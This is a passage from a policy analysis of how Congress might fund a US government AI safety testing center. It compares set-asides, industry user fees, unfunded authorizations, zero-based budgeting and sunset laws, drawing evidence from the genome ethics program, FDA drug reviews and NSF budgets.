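A more general argument is that testing costs little compared with the damage a disaster could do. Suppose an accident or attack involving AI could cause $1 trillion in damage. Raising the center's budget from $10 million to $100 million would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by about 1 in 11,000. Governments tend to spend too little when foreigners share the benefit, and companies have little reason to pay for protecting people who aren't their customers.

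The weak point of this argument is whether the money would have any effect. The center can't order a company to delay or change a model. Its tests reduce danger only if they find something the company missed and the company acts on it, or if they help other parts of the government prepare. If the extra $90 million achieved neither, the size of the possible disaster wouldn't justify spending it.

### The case for company money or a small budget

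AI companies profit from their models and know them best, so arguably they should pay for the tests. Industry fees already cover nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget and almost all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A fee that raised $100 million a year from the largest AI developers would be minor for companies that spend billions on computers, and taxpayers would not have to fund the tests.

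Companies can pay for safety testing without running the tests themselves. Self-testing is cheaper for the government, but a company under pressure to release a model may not look hard for problems that would delay it, and outsiders can't easily compare results between companies. In the car industry, manufacturers run crash tests, but government researchers also run their own and publish the results. A compulsory fee that the government collects and spends would protect the independence of government testing better than voluntary donations, which a company can withdraw after a bad report. An agency funded by fees may still become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

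Testing arguably needs little money. Developers usually let the center use their models without charge. Running a set of questions or simulated attacks on a finished model costs far less than training it, and a team can reuse many of its tests on the next model. A small expert team might therefore find most of the serious flaws. Britain's experience doesn't show whether this is true, because nobody has published a comparison of how many dangers the two institutes found per dollar.

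Reuse has limits, though. Evaluators can't use a test that models already pass easily to tell which of them is more dangerous, so they have to keep building harder ones. AI agents, which can work for hours with access to other computers, also need longer and more expensive tests than chatbots that only answer questions. These changes raise the total cost of testing over time, even if the cost per question falls.

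Hiring may be a tighter limit than money. In fiscal 2025, NIST had 81 positions for its AI work but used the equivalent of only 67 full-time employees for the year, and it didn't commit all of its AI money. That year's hiring restrictions and late spending decisions could explain some of the gap. Kratsios told the House that the experts the center needs can easily earn more at private companies. He wanted to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty" in government, and said that even this would require resources.

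If the center still couldn't pay above the normal government scale, a larger budget might add unfilled jobs without increasing testing. The June bill would let it pay more to a limited number of technical experts, and Obernolte proposed removing that limit. He withdrew this amendment, like the other one, because he didn't yet know the right figure.

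## Rules used to protect or redirect money

Ordinary budgeting has kept CAISSI's funding near $10 million a year. Legislators who want safety funding to grow faster, or at least to continue, can change the rules that set the amount. Governments have tried several such rules in other fields, including genetics, medicines and basic research.

### The genome project's ethics money

A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a larger budget for one purpose. In October 1988 James Watson, who directed the National Institutes of Health's part of the Human Genome Project, announced that some of its budget would pay for research on how the project might affect society. Employers and insurers might use genetic information against people, and the history of forced sterilization made the danger easy to imagine. The share began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades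 of ethical, legal, and social implications research*).

The Energy Department, the project's other main funder, had reserved nothing until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a 1989 hearing. It then committed 3 percent. In 1993 Congress required by law that the health institutes reserve at least 5 percent, but it set no minimum for the Energy Department. The department eventually closed its program, while the health institutes' program still exists. The law may not be the only explanation, because the department also had less reason to study medical genetics once the project ended.

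A budget set as a percentage of a larger one grows when the larger one does. The ethics program received $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 and $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's summary *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). That is 15 times as much, before adjusting for inflation, and supporters didn't have to win a separate increase each year.

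A 3 percent safety share of a $1 billion AI capability program would be $30 million. If the program grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach $6.2 billion after ten years and the safety share would reach $186 million. A separate $30 million safety budget growing at the ordinary 5.6 percent would reach only $52 million. But if Congress halved the original $1 billion program, the safety share would fall to $15 million, even if the military were still using every system it had already bought.

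The Pentagon's regular fiscal 2027 request for DAWG is $1 billion, so a 3 percent share would be about three times CAISI's budget. The same share of the full $54.6 billion request would be $1.6 billion, far more than the small number of AI safety specialists could use well. A cap, or permission to spend the money over several years, would reduce that problem.

The minimum has also worked much like a maximum. From 2018 to 2021 the ethics program received between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of the genome institute's budget for outside research. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the program's advisory group, thought 5 percent was absurdly low and asked, "What about 50:50?"

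### Who controls the reserved money

Watson's set-aside left the money for ethics work with the people whose project that work was meant to examine. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the advisory group's plan for a book on behavioral genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest, and the group had dissolved by 1997. Andrews later reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that "would talk and talk and never get anything done". Her falling-out with the institute may have biased her account, but Collins himself said the group's autonomy needed limits.

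The research continued, and Dolan and colleagues credit it with influencing the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and the court case that ended the patenting of natural human genes. Two of the three researchers work at a center that the program funds, and many other people campaigned on both issues, so it is hard to say how much the program contributed. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) included a chapter on the program subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?"

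An AI set-aside could fail in the same way. If DAWG controlled the 3 percent, its managers could spend it on routine debugging they would have paid for anyway, or avoid tests that might delay a drone they favor. Giving the money to an outside tester would help, but a law must authorize any transfer to another agency.

### The small-business share

The United States has a much larger set-aside for small companies. Since 1982, federal agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research have had to reserve part of it for the Small Business Innovation Research program. That share rose from 0.2 percent at the start to 3.2 percent in fiscal 2017, while the ethics share has stayed at 5 percent since 1991. Small companies have owners and employees in every congressional district, which probably helps explain the difference.

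The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 8 of the 11 participating agencies had not consistently met the spending requirement between fiscal 2006 and 2011. Agencies also have some freedom to decide which spending counts toward the total used to calculate the percentage. A similar rule for AI would have the same weakness, because a drone budget, for example, includes fuel, containers and training as well as software.

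Studies disagree on whether the money achieves anything. The economist Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that companies cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar they received. In 2017, Sabrina Howell used a stronger method, comparing companies that had barely won Energy Department grants with companies that had barely lost. She found that a first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, but the larger second grants had little effect.

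In a later study of the Air Force, Howell and her colleagues found that competitions open to any idea helped winners get venture capital and further military contracts. Traditional competitions, in which officials specified what they wanted, had no measurable effect. An AI safety set-aside might therefore do better if researchers could propose their own tests, although companies' commercial success is only a rough guide to the value of safety research.

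A set-aside can protect money from yearly bargaining but still depend on a law that expires. The program's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025 because legislators couldn't agree on its renewal, and for months agencies opened no new competitions.

### Fees from drug companies

Fees can pay for an agency's work without taking money from another program. By the late 1980s, drug makers were complaining that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took two years or more to review a new medicine. Under a 1992 law, the companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in the first year to about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Companies also pay yearly fees for the drugs they sell.

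The law lets the FDA collect fees only if its regular funding stays above a minimum, a rule meant to stop Congress from replacing tax money with fees. Without such a rule, if CAISI collected $10 million in fees for AI testing, appropriators could remove its existing $10 million, leaving it with no more money than before.

The FDA hired about 600 additional staff in the first five years of drug user fees. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Review times had begun to fall before the fee law passed, so the fees don't explain the whole drop. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that more reviewers led to faster reviews and that the source of their pay made little difference. This suggests that fees speed up reviews mainly by paying for more staff, and that ordinary appropriations of the same size would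 work about as well.

Critics worry about what the companies get in return. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each five-year renewal, and many of them concern speed. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data.

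In another 2008 study, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If those figures are roughly right, the fees did more good than harm, but the figures don't show whether the FDA would have been more cautious without the fees.

The fee law also required the FDA to keep up its own spending on drug reviews, so managers took staff and money from other work when budgets were tight. A fee for testing AI models could similarly draw NIST's experts away from cybersecurity or basic measurement.

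This system would be difficult to copy for AI. A drug company benefits from a faster review because it can't sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval, but an AI company can release a model without asking CAISI, so it would have little reason to pay for a test.

A law could make testing compulsory, but the requirement would still depend on staff. In comments on one proposed AI framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that mandatory testing would have only as much force as the center's capacity allowed. A small staff facing a rush of new models would have to delay releases or approve them after a brief look. Companies might be willing to pay for more testers to avoid the delays, as drug makers were.

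The institute counts roughly five leading developers. Raising $100 million from them would take an average of $20 million each, so one company's objections would matter far more to CAISSI than one drug maker's do to the FDA. Fixing the fee by law and setting testing goals without negotiating them with the companies would limit that influence.

### Authorizations that Congress doesn't fund

Congress can also authorize a larger budget without providing the money, as it did for NSF in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. Laws passed in 2002, 2007 and 2010 had also authorized steep yearly increases. The table gives Congressional Research Service figures for what followed, along with the final appropriation for 2026.

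| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, first year of the 2002 law | $5.54 billion | $5.32 billion | 96% |
| 2007, last year | $9.84 billion | $5.89 billion | 60% |
| 2008, first year of the 2007 law | $6.60 billion | $6.13 billion | 93% |
| 2013, last year of the 2010 law | $8.30 billion | $6.88 billion | 83% |
| 2023, first year of the 2022 law | $11.90 billion | $9.88 billion | 83% |
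| 2026, fourth year | $17.83 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

The gap between authorized and appropriated sums widened each time because the authorized sums rose quickly while appropriators made only small changes to the previous year's budget. NSF's regular appropriation grew by 2.6 percent a year from fiscal 2007 to 2013, while the second and third laws were in force, and by 2.8 percent a year over the next nine years, when no law authorized a sum. It grew faster under the 2002 law, at 4.1 percent a year, but it had grown by about 11 percent a year in the two years before.

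After four of these laws, NSF's inflation-adjusted budget was only about 2 percent larger in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2003. Growth might have been even slower without them, since legislators tend to pass such laws when they worry that research is falling behind.

Some programs did worse. The fiscal 2023 spending law gave a plan for regional technology hubs $500 million of its authorized $10 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. Before that law passed, the federation's *Congress May Miss CHIPS And Science Research Targets by Billions This December* warned that the authorized figure was "just a target".

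The 2022 act directly appropriated $39 billion to subsidize chip factories. It also appropriated $25 million to $50 million a year for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to train chip workers, according to an excerpt in an NSF budget document. Legislators could have funded the research the same way, but for most of it they only authorized future funding.

### Bills to fund AI testing

The 2026 proposals to write CAISSI into law all use authorizations, but the sums differ tenfold.

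| Proposal | Authorized for the center | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act, April | $10 million | 2027 only |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | $100 million a year | 2027–2029 |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, June | $20 million a year | 2027–2032 |

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), contains the smallest sum. It would establish the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations" and end its legal authority after six years. If a company gave the center information, the bill would also forbid agencies to use it to regulate that company. That might encourage companies to cooperate, but it would leave the government with fewer ways to act on a worrying result.

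Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It includes an earlier bill that would write the center into law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The $100 million figure comes from a blog post by the consulting company Tech Jacks Solutions, *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* (2026). NSF's experience shows that an authorization doesn't guarantee money. Appropriators could still give the center $10 million or nothing, so the post is wrong to describe the authorization as a funded mandate that would free the center from yearly uncertainty.

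The mistake matters because the draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The override would take effect without an appropriation, so states could lose some of their own protections while the federal center went unfunded. Overriding state laws only in years when Congress funded the center in full would reduce the risk.

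Obernolte's separate bill has cleared the House Science Committee, but it may wait a long time for a floor vote. None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Other bills would go further and create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Obernolte and Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Trahan later revised it. Senator Adam Schiff announced another, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy news site Transformer, describes Schiff's bill, the revised FRONTIER Act and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three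 would let the government block dangerous models.

A regulator with those powers would need far more staff than CAISSI has. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, describes outside checks, incident reports and civil penalties but doesn't mention a budget. Penalties wouldn't normally fund the regulator, because the money goes to the Treasury unless a law directs it elsewhere. Without an appropriation or a fee, any of these bills could create large duties with little money to carry them out. Sponsors would also have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

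### Zero-based budgets

Zero-based budgeting is meant to get rid of the base by making managers justify every dollar as if the program were new. Jimmy Carter adopted the method from the electronics company Texas Instruments when he was governor of Georgia in the early 1970s. As president, he ordered federal agencies to use it in 1977.

Managers divided their work into units and wrote several "decision packages" for each. One described the minimum level of service, another the current level, and others possible increases. Their superiors ranked all the packages and funded them in order until the money ran out. In theory, a good new program could outrank the minimum version of a weak existing one.

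Zero-based budgeting often left most of a program's existing budget protected, because managers set the minimum at a percentage of current spending, such as 80 percent. A program with $100 million then had only $20 million at risk, and everyone expected the rest to continue. There were also too many decision packages to read. Georgia produced around 10,000 in a year, so a governor who spent five minutes on each would have needed about 21 full working weeks.

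In 1962, the Agriculture Department tried to build its budget from zero, an approach called zero-base budgeting. Aaron Wildavsky and Arthur Hammond interviewed the officials afterward and found that it had taken a great deal of work and changed very few decisions. Thomas Lauth found in 1978 that Georgia officials using zero-base budgeting still mostly adjusted the previous year's budget. The budget scholar Allen Schick concluded the same year that the federal version had changed the vocabulary of budgeting more than the results. President Reagan's administration dropped the federal version in 1981.

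Several other states tried the method, usually in a weaker form that let agencies start from a percentage of last year's budget or review only some programs each year. These versions took less work but gave up much of the original aim. Laws and contracts also commit much of a government's money in advance, regardless of what officials write in their packages.

Another weakness of the method for AI is that CAISSI and DAWG belong to different departments, so nobody below the White House would rank a model test against a drone purchase. A review within the Pentagon could at least compare drone purchases with drone tests, and would be more manageable if it covered only a few large programs.

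### Sunset dates

A sunset law ends a program on a set date unless legislators renew it, whereas a program normally continues if they do nothing. Colorado passed the first general state law of this kind in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Many later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few sizable agencies. The US Senate passed a federal version 87 to 1 in 1978, but the House never did.

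Texas has kept its system, and a permanent commission with its own staff reviews each agency, usually every 12 years. Since 1977, legislators have abolished about 40 agencies outright and about 50 more whose duties they moved to other agencies. Most agencies survived, often with new rules about how they work. The deadlines seem to change how agencies are managed more than they free money.

A sunset date is also a greater threat to a testing office than to a drone program, which has more organized defenders. Lieu's bill would put a sunset date on CAISSI's legal authority, but no comparable date applies to the Pentagon's AI spending as a whole. If the bill passed in 2027, supporters would have to win a vote by 2033 to keep that authority. CAISSI could probably continue without the authority, as it does now.

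### Which rules have the best evidence

The devices are in order of how well the evidence shows that they can supply or move money.

| Device | Strength of the evidence | New law needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Strong for money, staff and speed; disputed for independence | Yes |
| Set-asides | Strong for steady money; mixed for results | Not to start one, but to make it last or move money between agencies |
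| Sunset dates | Some closures and reforms, little sign of large shifts in money | Yes |
| Authorizations | Repeated failure to deliver the promised sums | Yes |
| Zero-based budgets | Several trials with little change | No |

Fees rank first because several studies trace their effects, but the case for using them in AI is weaker than their rank suggests. That case depends on companies needing a regulator's approval, and AI companies don't need it. Set-asides are a closer match because the genome program used one to pay for research on the dangers of a technology the government was promoting, as a set-aside for AI safety would.

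A set-aside could also start sooner. A defense secretary could reserve a share of DAWG's money for testing, as Watson did for ethics, but the next secretary could cancel it. Appropriators could order a set-aside in the instructions that accompany the next spending bill, though they would have to renew it every year. Authorizing CAISSI would take longer and might add nothing to its budget, but it would make the center harder to abolish.
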